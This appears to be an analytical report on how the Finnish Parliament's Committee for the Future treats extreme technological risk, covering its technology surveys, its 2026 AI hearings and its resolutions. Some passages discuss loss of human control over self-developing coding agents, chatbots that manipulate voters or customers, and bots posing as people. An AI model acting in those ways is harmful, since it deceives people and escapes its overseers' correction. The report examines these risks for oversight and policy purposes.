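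Both questions, however, treat the catastrophe as an outside event that technology then helps to fight. Neither covers the possibility that a laboratory accident or a deliberately altered virus could cause the next pandemic, although Linturi had raised the issue of negligent and malicious work in the genetic engineering report the same year. They also leave out measures that would have reduced the harm, such as mask stockpiles or earlier warning. To learn from COVID-19 about extreme risk, the committee would have needed at least one question about the next outbreak.

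### Threats and opportunities in sustainable development

In *Towards a Better Future*, subtitled "Technological opportunities and threats to the promotion of sustainable development", Linturi compared the 20 transformations of the 2018 survey with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The study first appeared in Finnish as *Kohti parempaa tulevaisuutta!* (2020). It kept the survey's horizon of 2037, although the goals are for 2030.

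The committee explained in the foreword that the study explores what the world could be like if people combined the new technologies "in the most sustainable way possible" (p. 5). On that premise, threats fall outside the main scenario. The figures also focus on benefits, rating each transformation by how widely it could help the goals. The foreword lists the transformations starting with the widest positive effect. Learning verified by AI is first with 4.18, followed by energy and the acquisition of information with 3.88 each, and entertainment is last with 1.12 (pp. 6–7).

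Each goal also has a score, which reflects how many different technologies could help with it. Ending poverty scores 3.9, and action on climate change is ninth with 2.2 (pp. 8–9). The committee warned that a goal can score low even when the most relevant technology is developing fast, and gave clean energy as its example. This is a serious defect in the scoring of climate change, because the harm may be irreversible and a single cheap source of clean power could do more to prevent it than a dozen minor inventions.

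Still, the committee describes one threat well in the foreword. It calls the shift in work and income towards self-sufficiency, sharing and very small businesses the most controversial of the 20 (p. 7). Solar panels, 3D printers and online platforms may let people live with less help from employers, banks and tax-funded services. People who no longer need these may then care less about common rules or about nature outside their own surroundings. But sustainable development depends on broad commitment to shared decisions while the world's population is still growing.

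A reader can follow each step of this mechanism and dispute it, for instance by pointing out that self-employed farmers have often been keen on politics. The committee did not estimate the likelihood or say who should act, and it added that the net effect on poverty was positive. A net effect is a poor way to assess a threat of this kind, because higher incomes for poor households do not restore a weakened willingness to make common decisions.

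Elsewhere in the foreword the committee passed over obvious drawbacks. It wrote that "Crowdsourced safety solutions prevent crime" (p. 9) but did not mention that neighbours who film the street for criminals also film everyone else. It also expected international cooperation to rely on reputations built on trust platforms (p. 9). Whoever owned such a platform could shut people out of trade by lowering their rating, and a study of threats ought to examine that kind of concentrated power.

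### Advanced AI and the removal of bottlenecks

None of the 100 titles in the 2014 survey refers to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), software that improves itself, or human control of machines. The closest are "Simulation and mapping of brain" (p. 85) and "Internet for robots" (p. 142). In the sustainable development study, AI appears in three of the 20 chapter titles on the transformations. In those titles, it takes over work and services, processes data that people have gathered, and verifies what they have learned. The committee also listed AI among twelve groups of technologies that it called building blocks of a more sustainable future (p. 7).

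The genetic engineering report mentions control once. Linturi expected that once scientists could simulate a whole cell, they could test genetic changes digitally, "with both humans and AI controlling the tests" (p. 18). He meant this as good news, and it may be for drug development. He did not ask what would happen if somebody gave the AI a harmful goal, or if it ran many more experiments than people could check. The passage names no danger, so the other four of the five questions do not apply.

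Part of the difficulty is that the RTI lists technologies, while loss of control, like a pandemic, is an event that several technologies and human decisions would bring about together. The RTI can have an entry for neural networks, but not for "people can no longer switch the system off". The Parliament of Finland describes the government's Report on the Future as using scenarios, paths and wild cards, and these suit events better.

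The 2026 survey raises a further problem. According to EPTA, its entries are meant to identify "capability shifts that may remove important technical, economic, institutional, or operational constraints", but some constraints protect people. Building a virus takes years of training, and this scarcity of skill has probably done more to prevent biological attacks than any law. A rule that a doctor must approve an AI system's prescription is an institutional constraint, and so is an engineer's right to stop an automated power station. A rater who regards such safeguards as bottlenecks will count their removal as progress.

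The technology surveys could address dangers within their entries. The entry on trustworthy AI, one of the top three in the ranking, could treat human control as the thing to secure, and an entry on gene editing could cover screening and detection alongside cheaper tools. Much depends on whether the models were told to look for harm, as they had to be in the trial with humanoid robots. Readers can check this in the relevant entries in Attachment 2 and in the effects on security and power structures in Attachment 3.

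### A survey of opportunities

The simplest explanation for these omissions is that the committee asked for opportunities. The first survey's title mentions 100 of them. In 2013 Finland was looking for new industries after the decline of Nokia's phone business, and the survey was meant to show where Finnish firms might sell. Leaving out bioterrorism does not make a list of promising technologies dishonest.

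But even a guide to useful technologies has to warn about dangers, and the explanation gets weaker with each survey. By 2018 the committee also wanted legislative objectives that would ease adoption of the technologies, although some technologies need laws that slow them down or attach conditions. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues later described the method's primary use as "long-term policy evaluation and design". Legislators need to know the likely harms to do that work. The committee reported in the 2020 preface that the results had informed regulatory planning in Finland (p. 7), so officials were using them for more than inspiration.

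The objection that Parliament had no companion survey of dangers therefore has merit, though the committee commissioned work that comes close. Besides the gene technology hearings, it had Professor Ahlqvist, who co-wrote the first survey, write a report on 20 tensions that new technologies create in society. The committee turned these into questions, including one on opportunities and risks and one on whether a technology centralises or distributes power, and used several of them in the 2020 preface (pp. 6–7). The questions are good prompts for discussion, but a question about extremes needs an answer for each technology. In 2020 the committee answered it by pointing to Linturi's examples, including the doubtful one about anthrax.

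A companion survey could have covered dangers without another 2,000 scores by starting from perhaps twenty events, such as the release of an engineered virus, a long failure of the payment system or the capture of a surveillance network by an extremist government. Using the existing list of 100 technologies and much of the same news, specialists could have set out which technologies made each event easier to cause, which made it easier to stop, and whether the country could recover. A public list of ways to cause a catastrophe might help someone who wanted to cause one, so the survey would have had to leave out technical detail. The committee could have heard the most sensitive parts in a closed meeting.

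## The committee's reports and hearings on artificial intelligence

The committee orders surveys and also questions experts in hearings. The fullest record of its hearings on AI dates from February 2026, when two meetings had "the threats and opportunities of AI" on their agendas.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2022 the committee published a study of the whole field of AI, *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future", TuVJ 1/2022). It describes the field as it stood months before ChatGPT was released.

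The committee's members summarised the study in two sentences of their reply to the government's latest Report on the Future, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026, p. 34). The first dates the study to just before the breakthrough of generative AI. The second says that AI was already affecting more than the digital world once people connected it to other technologies, as in driverless vehicles and preventive health care. The members built on this a page later, arguing that technologies have their greatest long-term effect through such connections. Their summary does not mention general AI, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, or AI that people can no longer control.

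A year earlier, in 2021, members reportedly questioned a language model at a committee session. Such a session can teach politicians much about what the technology does well and badly, but it is poor evidence about anything else, because a model bears no responsibility for its answers and may answer differently if asked again. The short history of the committee's AI work in the 2026 report lists only publications and omits the session.

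The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in the same year. Parliament's Grand Committee normally settles the Finnish Parliament's view on EU proposals, so the Committee for the Future could at most have sent it an opinion. In 2026 the members quoted three of their earlier opinions, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, on foresight in the EU, the security environment and the welfare of future generations. They quoted none on AI law or national AI policy. The committee may have given such an opinion, but none visibly shaped the 2026 argument. The AI Act comes up once, when experts suggest that clear labels on AI-made content could be an effective way to meet its transparency duty (p. 20).

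### From a hearing to a text

The committee heard experts on the Report on the Future in two rounds. In autumn 2025 it asked for general assessments of the government's work. It then chose seven themes for the spring, including AI.

Some first-wave experts had complained that the government did not consider how developments that follow no linear or manageable path, such as radical technology and wild cards, would affect its scenarios (p. 8). The members could have followed this up with a hearing on loss of control over AI. Instead, they decided to look at how AI might influence people's thinking online and what else mattered about the spread of autonomous AI agents, and they added a concern about young people's jobs (p. 19). An expert could have raised loss of control under the second topic, but the members did not ask about it.

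In Finnish committees the counsel normally drafts the list of witnesses, and members can suggest others. A witness speaks, answers questions and usually hands in a written statement. The meetings are closed unless the committee decides to open them. The secretary writes minutes, which list names, attachments and attendance but leave out what anybody said. The secretariat then drafts the committee's conclusions and a summary of the evidence, and the members amend and adopt the text.

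The minutes of the two meetings are Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026) and Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 7/2026 vp* (2026). They name these witnesses on AI:

| Date | Witness | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Juhani Eronen | Leading expert, National Cyber Security Centre | Spoken and written |
| 25 February | Heidi Hanhijärvi | Analyst, European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats | Spoken |
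| 25 February | Anna-Mari Wallenberg | Consortium leader and university lecturer, University of Helsinki | Spoken and written |
| 25 February | Juha Ilkka | Leading preparedness expert, National Emergency Supply Agency | Written |
| 25 February | CRITICAL | Research project | Written |
| 27 February | Hanna Smith | Professor of practice, University of Vaasa | Spoken and written |
| 27 February | Panu Moilanen | Researcher and lecturer, University of Jyväskylä | Spoken and written |

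The list leans towards security. Three of the five speakers have worked on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks combined with disinformation. None of the five came from a company that develops advanced AI models or an institute that tests them. They could be expected to know how a hostile state might use AI, but judging whether an AI system might stop obeying its own operators takes different expertise.

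The two meetings lasted two hours and 18 minutes in total, including other business. At each, four members stayed for the whole item that included AI, and others came or went during it. The committee lacked a quorum throughout the first meeting but had one when it began to hear Smith and Moilanen at the second, which was held remotely. The committee can hear witnesses without a quorum because it makes no decisions at hearings. Absent members could read the witnesses' statements, except for Hanhijärvi's, because the minutes list none from her. They could have learned of her evidence only through colleagues' notes and the secretariat's summary.

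The summary, printed in the committee report about eight weeks later, generally refers to "experts" and rarely identifies a speaker, so readers can seldom match a claim to a person in the table.

### Deepfakes and persuasion

Most of the evidence on the first topic concerned false content. Experts told the committee that convincing deepfakes, fabricated recordings that look or sound real, take less and less skill and money to make. They also described "AI sludge", large amounts of repetitive or empty material that make meaningful information hard to find. Some false content is accidental, as when a language model cites a source inaccurately or invents something plausible and other people pass it on. AI agents might produce research faster than people can verify it, which would make it harder to judge which knowledge is reliable.

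False signals can also mislead the authorities. This is more dangerous than a voter believing a fake video, because a government that misreads events may respond to a crisis that isn't happening or miss a real one. The summary covers this point in one sentence.

The second part of the evidence was about persuasion aimed at particular people. Experts described "large behavioural models", which simulate how groups react so that influence campaigns can be automated and run on a large scale. A campaign can use public information and a person's online traces to fit a message to that person's tastes and prejudices, which makes it especially hard to notice or resist. A chatbot can work the message into an ordinary conversation, and bots can join social media discussions without the other participants realising they are machines.

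According to the summary, research has found that even short conversations with a chatbot can persuade a voter to switch candidates, especially if the bot is polite (p. 19). The committee gave no reference or figures, though the finding's importance depends on how many voters switch and whether the effect lasts until election day.

Experts thought it possible that language models in use already contained large amounts of content serving Russian and Chinese interests. They advised watching whether social media companies give in to demands from states. They also saw no technical obstacle to customer service bots that manipulate customers, and warned that people may become attached to an AI they talk to.

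The committee acknowledged that the hearings concentrated on threats and that few beneficial uses of persuasion came up. One was "nudging", in which a bot steers people towards choices that are good for them or for everybody. Nudging deserved closer scrutiny, because a bot that can persuade people to make healthy choices can also persuade them to do other things, and somebody has to decide what is good for them. A project on young people's critical reading, almost certainly CRITICAL, added that AI could make information more accessible and help young people take part in society if they understood AI well enough to know when to think for themselves.

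Experts also explained that AI can help defenders by detecting disinformation and anomalies in real time, mapping campaigns, analysing networks of accounts and supporting countermeasures. They did not estimate whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### Agents and who answers for them

The summary defines agents as AI systems that can act independently to some degree. Experts told the committee that agents are becoming more common in customer service, preparing applications, searching for information and building a picture of a situation. A single conversational service could find the right office for a citizen, fill in a form and answer questions at any hour, so the citizen would not need to know how the administration is organised.

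The experts said that keeping agents safe requires developers to consider carefully how much independence and memory an agent should have, and what permissions and access to other systems (p. 20). Limits on these are practical forms of human control. If an agent can draft a benefit decision but can't send it, an official has time to catch a mistake. If it can also pay out money and change its own instructions, the official may not discover the mistake until after the payment has been made.

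The other problem was who is legally responsible when an agent makes a decision on its own: the manufacturer, the "integrator" that built the AI into a service, or the user. The committee recorded this question without answering it. There is a case for holding each of them responsible, since the manufacturer knows the model best, the integrator chose its permissions, and the user set the task. If a law leaves the matter open, each can blame the other two, and nobody has a strong reason to pay for safeguards. The committee is well placed to raise such a question, but it did not ask which ministry should settle it.

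### Young people's jobs

The committee also requested a statement on how AI affects young people's chances of finding work. The summary does not name the expert, but the most likely author is Antti Kauhanen, research director of the Finnish economic research institute ETLA, who is on the list of those who sent written statements.

According to the statement, early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in the United States. No such effect was visible in Finland or Denmark. The expert suggested that Finnish companies might be slower to adopt the technology (p. 21).

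The opinion that the Employment and Equality Committee had sent the Committee for the Future on 12 February complicates this explanation. Työelämä- ja tasa-arvovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about half of Finnish companies with at least ten employees reported using AI, and it puts Finland among the leading EU countries on this measure. Finnish companies may be among Europe's leaders and still trail American ones, and much of their use is shallow. Companies using generative AI most commonly let individual employees try it, and few had looked for ways to rebuild their whole business around it. If jobs disappear only when companies reorganise, the lack of an effect on jobs in Finland may mean that this reorganisation has not happened yet.

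According to the same opinion, the number of specialists in Finland grew by almost a third between 2010 and 2022, while the number of office and customer service workers fell by more than a quarter. This shift came from digitalisation in general, well before generative AI, so it does not show what AI will do, but it is evidence that new technology can help one group and hurt another in the same economy.

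The expert argued that new graduates should find AI easier to adopt because they have no old routines to unlearn. But checking the quality of AI's output often takes experience, which beginners have traditionally gained by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work, the "journeyman" stage of a career may disappear. The expert recommended teaching students to assess and direct AI, having companies and the public sector design new forms of workplace learning together, and offering workers short retraining courses.

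Members also discussed whether a new "Engels' pause" was beginning. The term refers to a period of the industrial revolution, above all in Britain, when wages lagged behind productivity. The fear is that this could happen again and cause unrest. This is a serious social risk, but a government can correct it later through taxes, wages and education, as governments eventually did the first time.

### The scenario for 2035

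The most far-reaching evidence was a scenario for 2035 whose source the committee describes only as an expert body (pp. 20–21). Its subject fits the work of the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Emergency Supply Agency, both of which gave evidence on AI, but other organisations on the committee's full witness list could also have written it.

In the scenario, AI has become a long production chain. It runs from data and model training, through online services and coding agents, to critical systems in companies and public authorities. Its parts come from many countries and include cloud services, specialised chips, open-source software and data streams. As the chain gets longer, a fault or security breach at one link can spread until the whole system fails.

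Relying on a few large suppliers makes this worse. The scenario compares this reliance to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. One supplier's breakdown, software update or business decision could affect tens or hundreds of processes in several sectors at once. The more closely AI controls physical processes, the more easily such a fault causes material damage. The scenario's practical conclusion is that society should invest in its general ability to recover as well as in the security of individual systems.

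This part of the scenario is convincing because it describes a mechanism step by step and covers the kind of shared failure that the technology surveys omit.

The paper then described AI systems that develop themselves, using coding agents that write, test and improve working software on their own, partly without direct human control. Permanent software products would matter less, while written requirements, software ecosystems and access to computing power would matter more. Organisations would rely on systems that keep learning and adapting. The result would be a race between self-developing systems that provide services and those that attack them.

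This account already contains much of what could lead to loss of control. People have stopped checking some of the changes. A defender who pauses to review each new version falls behind the attacker, which discourages supervision. Once the systems run public services or power supplies, switching them off causes serious disruption.

But the scenario ends before anyone tries and fails to regain control. None of its systems works against its own operator, hides what it is doing or resists correction. The attacking systems do what the attackers want, so they are a faster kind of cyber threat. The scenario does not address whether an operator could still return to an earlier version after a thousand automatic changes, or whether anybody would still understand the current one. Neither the scenario nor the committee's summary estimates how likely these events are.

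According to the statement, the key uncertainty was whether the transition would take place in a managed way or some actors would fall behind for good, rather than whether AI would develop (p. 21). The Finnish word *hallitusti* ("in a managed way") can also mean "under control", but here it describes the transition, not AI itself. The permanent harm the statement describes is to those who adopt the technology too slowly. That worry favours faster adoption, while a worry about losing control of AI might favour slower adoption, at least in critical systems. A country could consistently adopt AI quickly in its offices and slowly in its power stations, but the evidence doesn't include this distinction.

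According to the paper, Finland and the EU could use their position in 6G and telecommunications to influence whether AI runs on a few central platforms or closer to sensors, devices and physical processes. The local approach could reduce dependence on central cloud services, shorten delays and make the system more tolerant of faults, but it would require building security, governance and monitoring into the technology from the beginning. Many local systems are also harder to inspect or recall than one central system.

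Members could easily have tested the scenario by asking a ministry how long an agency could keep working if it had to switch off its AI the next day. The answer would have measured both the agency's dependence on suppliers and its ability to stop a system. Members did not need to wait until 2035 to ask, because programmers were already using agents that write and test code in early 2026.

The Committee for the Future also reported what experts had told Parliament's Audit Committee about general AI (p. 21). They had said that if AI could perform any cognitive task that people can, it would have wider effects than electricity or semiconductors once did. The summary discusses this in the context of productivity and does not cover what such a system might do if its goals were wrong.

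### What the members kept

After the evidence come the committee's own conclusions, and the passage on technology is short enough to compare point by point (pp. 34–35).

| Subject | What the committee heard | What the members concluded |
|---|---|---|
| False content and persuasion | Deepfakes, messages fitted to one person, bots passing as people | AI can distort people's view of reality and can serve to undermine democracy |
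| Agents | Limits on independence and permissions; unclear legal responsibility | Cooperating agents are a coming technology; nothing on responsibility |
| Young people's jobs | A 16 per cent fall in the United States, no visible effect in Finland | Access to work is harder in the United States, and people fear the same in Finland |
| A few dominant suppliers | One fault could hit many sectors at once | Not mentioned |
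| Self-developing systems | A race between services and attackers | Not mentioned |

The conclusions include the fear about jobs but omit the most useful qualification, that the expert had looked for the effect in Finland and not found it.

The loss of the last two subjects matters more because they were the parts of the evidence that dealt with large-scale failure. The members wrote in general terms that the hearings had given a picture of an AI society similar to the one in the new technology survey. A reader would hardly guess from this that the picture included software rewriting itself in a race with attackers.

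Limited space partly excuses the committee for not mentioning self-developing systems, since it had seven themes to cover and had decided to concentrate on what matters in 25 years or more. But by that standard, these systems deserved a mention more than the growing revenues of data companies, which the committee did include.

The members added one important point of their own, that a fierce geopolitical race lies behind the new technologies and makes it hard to reach international agreements that limit the risks (p. 35). This is a reason to take extreme risks seriously, because a danger that no country can contain alone is harder to control when countries won't cooperate. The members did not say which risks they meant. They concluded that it would be wise to promote AI that helps fight ecological crises and increases global well-being. Parliament's resolution on AI, which asks the government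 to improve preparedness, is equally general.

### Delhi and the debate of 27 May

The deputy chair, Timo Harakka of the Social Democrats, represented the committee at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 17–21 February 2026. The summit was the latest in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Harakka reported on the trip on 25 February, at the same meeting as the first AI hearing, and submitted a written travel report. As usual, the minutes do not record what he said. The committee's April report does not mention the summit.

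Harakka's views on AI policy are clearer in the plenary debate of 27 May, recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). The committee had published its new technology survey that morning, and Parliament was discussing its reply to the Report on the Future. Harakka noted that other parliaments had hurriedly set up committees on digitalisation, as in Germany, or on AI, as in Ireland. He compared this to founding a committee on the internal combustion engine in the middle of the industrial revolution. He argued that technology is only one of many upheavals, and that members should study it together with society, health, population and the limits of the planet.

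He was right that a narrow committee can miss effects outside its field, but a broad committee has less time for each subject. In the hearings of February 2026, the members had seven themes to cover and two meetings on AI, which left little time to follow an unfamiliar scenario to its end. Finland wouldn't need an AI committee to fix this, since a third meeting with a specialist in the safety of advanced models might have been enough.

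Harakka also mentioned that the committee had never voted in 32 years, and he stressed the value of unanimous reports. Unanimity gives a resolution weight whichever parties are in government. It also means that a member who thought the AI passage too mild would have had to persuade everyone else or break with tradition.

Anna Kontula, the chair, presented AI as part of the last of the report's five messages. She said AI could bring significant opportunities but could also increase inequality, destabilise the labour market and make hostile influence possible. She called preparation necessary and urgent. Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, another member, spoke about power: who controls the data, who owns the algorithms and on whose terms information moves. She wanted the state to understand technology even when buying it from private companies, which is close to the experts' concern about dependence on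 a few suppliers.

No speaker raised loss of control. Ville Kaunisto of the National Coalition Party came closest to a general theory of technological risk. Referring to a newspaper article, he compared AI to the car. People invented cars, then the dangers appeared, and then legislators responded with measures such as seat belts and driving licences. He wanted Finland to be bold and to accept occasional failure. He also expected a quieter period in which society works out how to use AI, because he thought such a pause often comes just when people believe progress will never slow down.

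The comparison with cars works for most of what the committee heard about. Deepfakes, biased bots and lost junior jobs cause damage gradually, and lawmakers can learn from the first cases. It works badly for a fault that hits hundreds of processes at once, and worse for systems that people can no longer correct, because each car accident leaves the rest of the traffic running and the legislators in charge. Kaunisto's expectation of a pause also fits poorly with the report he was supporting, in which the committee wrote that AI capabilities were changing from month to month (p. 34).

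Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, who attended, praised the committee's work. He spoke about the timing of the reports and the interests of future generations but did not mention AI. The second part of the government's Report on the Future, due by the end of the spring session, gives the committee another chance to raise AI in the plenary.

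## How the committee answers the government's Report on the Future

Through the winter of 2025–26 the committee was preparing Parliament's reply to the first part of the government's Report on the Future. The hearings on AI were part of this work, and AI was one of seven themes. The first part of the report surveys how the world around Finland may change, and the second develops one theme and proposes measures. Parliament answers each part separately.

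### From the ministries to the plenary and back

| Step | Who acts | The latest case |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Officials from all ministries | Review of 26 drivers of change, 2024 |
| Report | The government | VNS 7/2025, with scenarios to 2045 |
| Referral | The plenary | Opinions from other committees due by 1 March 2026 |
| Hearings | The Committee for the Future | Autumn 2025 and spring session 2026 |
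| Committee report | The Committee for the Future | 22 April 2026 |
| Debate and decision | The plenary | 27 May 2026 |
| Follow-up | The government, in its annual report | From 2027 |

Civil servants write the first part of the report. According to *Tulevaisuusselonteon I osa* (Höijer 2026), slides that the Environment Ministry's research director prepared for a regional event, the Prime Minister's Office coordinates the work and all the ministries take part. Their review of the drivers of change runs to nearly 500 pages. Each driver has a ministry that must keep it up to date, so the next report can build on existing material. Höijer noted in February 2026 that the updating was under way.

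After the government gives its report, the plenary sends it to the Committee for the Future and invites other committees to comment. In this case it invited all sixteen, and seven replied. The Commerce Committee and the Transport and Communications Committee did not, although they cover technology, technical safety and the cyber security of public networks, and are the most likely to handle a law on AI. The Finance Committee, which handles the budget, did not reply either. Opinions are voluntary, and committees with bills to finish have good reason to skip them.

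Committees that reply hold their own hearings first. The Defence Committee's (Puolustusvaliokunta) opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 15/2025 vp* (2025), lists witnesses including Jaana Tapanainen-Thiess of the Prime Minister's Office, who also appeared before the Committee for the Future, and officials from the defence and transport ministries. The Defence Committee found the scenarios useful for planning and said that defence experts must help write future reports.

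Sixteen members and deputies from eight parties settled the final text of the committee report on 22 April 2026, and none attached a dissent. Parliament tabled it on 26 May for debate the next day, according to Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 55/2026 vp* (2026). The Speaker set aside at most an hour for the debate, and nine people spoke, at least five of them committee members. Aino-Kaisa Pekonen of the Left Alliance wondered why so few of her colleagues were in the chamber, after hearing how much the committee interests foreign parliaments.

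Parliament approved the committee's proposal that afternoon and sent its decision to the government in a letter, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026). It made no change of substance. (The committee had asked the government for two "future deeds" in each term, *tulevaisuustekoa*, where it meant two reports, *tulevaisuusselontekoa*. The letter has the right word.)

### Four worlds and fourteen uncertainties

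The government's report contains four scenarios: a world of cooperation, a world of tech giants, a world of blocs and a crumbling world. Juha Hänninen of the National Coalition Party told the plenary that in these worlds cooperation grows stronger or weaker, a few owners control technology, the division into blocs deepens, or the whole system starts to fall apart.

Behind the scenarios are 14 critical uncertainties, and the officials sketched four paths to 2045 for each. They used scenario quadrants, a common technique in which the writer crosses two open questions, gives each two opposite answers and describes the four corners. For technology, one could ask whether development speeds up or stalls, and whether many people or few control it. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta lists the resulting paths (pp. 4–5), including these:

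| Uncertainty | The four paths |
|---|---|
| Technology | Technological struggle; techno-optimism; technological recession; "techno-dynasties" |
| Security | Security for the few; existential insecurity; a safe world; uncertain security |
| Russia | A Putin-like, a democratising or a fascist Russia; a Russia of regions |
| Democracy and the rule of law | Rule by veto; a high-trust democracy; controlling authoritarianism; big companies in power |

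The other ten uncertainties are the European Union, the United States, China, the global economy, the green transition, planetary boundaries, skills, values, welfare and migration.

The government's report does not list AI as a separate uncertainty or driver, but places it under disruptive technologies, one of the 26 drivers. Judging by their names, the four paths for technology differ in how fast it develops and who profits from it, and none is named for people losing control of it. The committee's incomplete list of the government's wild cards has no entry for AI either. Besides those mentioned earlier, it includes an arms race in space, private currencies, the growing importance of Africa and the end of the traditional party system. A scenario about tech giants shows that the officials took the concentration of technological power seriously, but that is a different danger from a system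 that its own operators cannot correct.

The government expects none of the four scenarios to come true as written, so it looked for measures that would make sense in all of them, such as strengthening the rules-based international order and assessing how laws affect later generations. The committee thought the chapter on these measures could even count as one of the main results (p. 4), and the environment, defence and grand committees approved of the approach.

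Looking for measures that work in every scenario is sensible for education or public finances but less suited to rare catastrophes. A reserve payment system costs money in all four scenarios but is worth having only if the ordinary system fails, so a planner who keeps only the measures that are useful in all four may well discard it. The officials could have corrected this bias by testing the measures against wild cards.

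### What the experts objected to

In the first wave of hearings, in autumn 2025, the committee asked experts to judge the government's foresight, how officials had produced the report, and its continuity from term to term. The experts called the report systematic and of high quality, but criticized it for leaving out Latin America, the Nordic countries, the Baltic states and most of Asia outside China (p. 8). They also found that it pays little attention to Finland's ageing population and low birth rate. Another criticism was that nobody has said who will check whether a scenario is starting to come true, or by what measure (p. 9).

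The most important criticism for anyone interested in extreme risk was the lack of probabilities for the scenarios and the developments behind them. The experts said this made it harder for politicians to set priorities.

The government has a partial answer. Fourteen uncertainties with four paths each allow 4<sup>14</sup> combinations, about 268 million. If the uncertainties were independent and a forecaster had an even chance of picking the right path for each, the chance of getting all fourteen right would be 1 in 16,384. A percentage attached to a complete scenario therefore gives very little information, and politicians who took it literally could neglect the other three scenarios.

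The answer does not cover single developments. An official can give a probability to a statement such as "A failure at one cloud provider stops two essential services in Finland for a week before 2035", and anyone can check it afterwards. Rough estimates would also help with wild cards. An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening by 2045 and a cost of €100 billion has an expected cost of €2 billion, more than a certain loss of €1 billion. Expected cost understates harm that money cannot repair, so irreversible events would need a separate mark. A Finnish ministry could hardly publish some estimates, such as the probability that Russia breaks up, without causing a diplomatic incident, but it could give them to the committee in a closed meeting.

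The experts also found that the government had done well to raise radical technology and wild cards but had not worked out how they would affect the scenarios or politicians' options (p. 8).

The committee names nine wild cards, and running each through the four scenarios would have taken only 36 short passages. If space debris knocked out satellites, for example, states in a world of cooperation might share the remaining capacity. In a world of tech giants, the company with working satellites would set the price, and in a world of blocs each side would keep its own for its armed forces. Finland would need to prepare differently in each case. The same exercise with a sudden advance in AI, or with an AI system that nobody could safely switch off, would have given committee members something specific to question ministers about.

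### The committee's own view

The committee took up both criticisms in its conclusions. It wrote that the government's report would be easier to use if the probability of the scenarios and drivers were assessed more systematically, and that assessing how large an effect each driver could have would help to include wild cards whose timing is hard to predict (p. 36). This passage begins as a list of points from the hearings, so it could be read as the experts' view alone, but Anna Kontula, the chair, said in the plenary that the committee shared the experts' wish for probabilities and estimates of impact.

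The members explained the gap by observing that a report written by officials mostly describes futures as the state sees them. Such a report treats epidemics, volcanic eruptions, tsunamis, solar storms and the tipping points of ecosystems as wild cards, slightly apart from the "actual" foresight, and may leave out even the social effects of radical technology (p. 36). This is a good diagnosis, because ministries plan for what their departments already handle, which excludes dangers that have not happened yet.

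None of the committee's eight resolutions requires probabilities, an assessment of impact or better use of wild cards. The committee did write a resolution on dialogues in response to another of the experts' criticisms. The experts had praised the 40 dialogues that the Erätauko Foundation and its partners held with citizens, especially young people, but could not tell how the results had influenced the scenarios (p. 9). The committee could also have asked for probabilities in one sentence, but chose not to.

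For the second wave, in the spring session, the members chose themes that filled some of the gaps. The officials had looked outwards from Finland, so the committee asked how Finland and the changing world order look from Russia, China, the Middle East and the global South. It also heard evidence on AI, the Arctic, environmental measures with several benefits, the fairness of the green transition and the long-term effects of the ecological crisis.

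The committee also asked the ministries how they use foresight. Several admitted that they produce plenty of it but do not connect it systematically to budgets, which still rest largely on past figures. Collecting the information leaves little time for analysis, and in some ministries the leadership does not require anyone to use the results (pp. 11–12). These answers matter because the same ministries have to carry out Parliament's resolutions.

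### Eight resolutions and one timetable

| No. | What Parliament requires of the government | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep two reports in each term but change their order and timing | Analysis about a year before the election; theme report at the start of the term |
| 2 | Use dialogues with civil society groups to assess the report's questions from the point of view of everyday life | No date |
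| 3 | Improve preparedness for the changes that AI brings, and for uncertainty and continuing crises | No date |
| 4 | Look across sectors for opportunities that support renewal after crises and new business | No date |
| 5 | Secure Finland's competitiveness in skills, new technology and sustainable growth | No date |
| 6 | Allow for ecological crises in food security and other critical functions, and keep working to solve them | No date |
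| 7 | Promote the participation of children and young people | No date |
| 8 | Promote a law on responsibility between generations | No date |

The committee addresses every demand to the government as a whole and names no ministry as responsible for any of them. Only the resolution on the two reports is precise enough for an outsider to judge in 2031 whether the government complied.

### The resolution on AI

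In the third resolution Parliament requires the government to raise its preparedness for "the challenges of change created by AI" and, more generally, for living with uncertainty and continuing crises. The resolution sets no baseline, so a minister could truthfully report a training course for civil servants as progress. AI concerns the ministries responsible for business, finance, transport, education, justice and defence, and each can assume that another will take the lead.

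There is a case for such general wording. The committee had written that AI's capabilities change from month to month and that new challenges soon replace the ones that look urgent today (p. 34). A demand about deepfakes might be out of date before the government reported on it, but a demand for a procedure would stay relevant much longer. Parliament could have required the government to report every year which essential services depend on the same AI supplier, or asked the Ministry of Justice to propose by a certain date who is liable when an AI agent makes a decision on its own. The members had heard evidence on both problems.

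The word "preparedness" also limits what the government has to consider. It suggests adapting to changes that others cause, and a government can prepare for AI without trying to influence its development. This is partly realistic for a country of 5.6 million people, but Finland votes on EU law. The Grand Committee's opinion reminded the Committee for the Future that each year the government brings Parliament a strategy for influencing the EU, and it called for those discussions to start earlier (pp. 10–11). A resolution could have required the government to include limits on dangerous AI systems among its aims in that strategy.

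The fifth resolution, on competitiveness, favours faster use of new technology. This is compatible with the demand for preparedness, but a ministry that must choose between them can show export figures more easily than preparedness.

### A law of responsibility to future generations

Parliament's eighth resolution requires the government to promote a law on responsibility between generations. In 2022 parliament had already required the government to improve how officials assess the future effects of laws, so that legislation would take better account of future generations. In 2024 the committee wrote in an opinion on a government bill that Finland should consider a law to ensure real commitment. In 2026 an expert group at the Ministry of Education and Culture proposed writing the rights of future generations into law as binding obligations and including them in the assessment of decisions.

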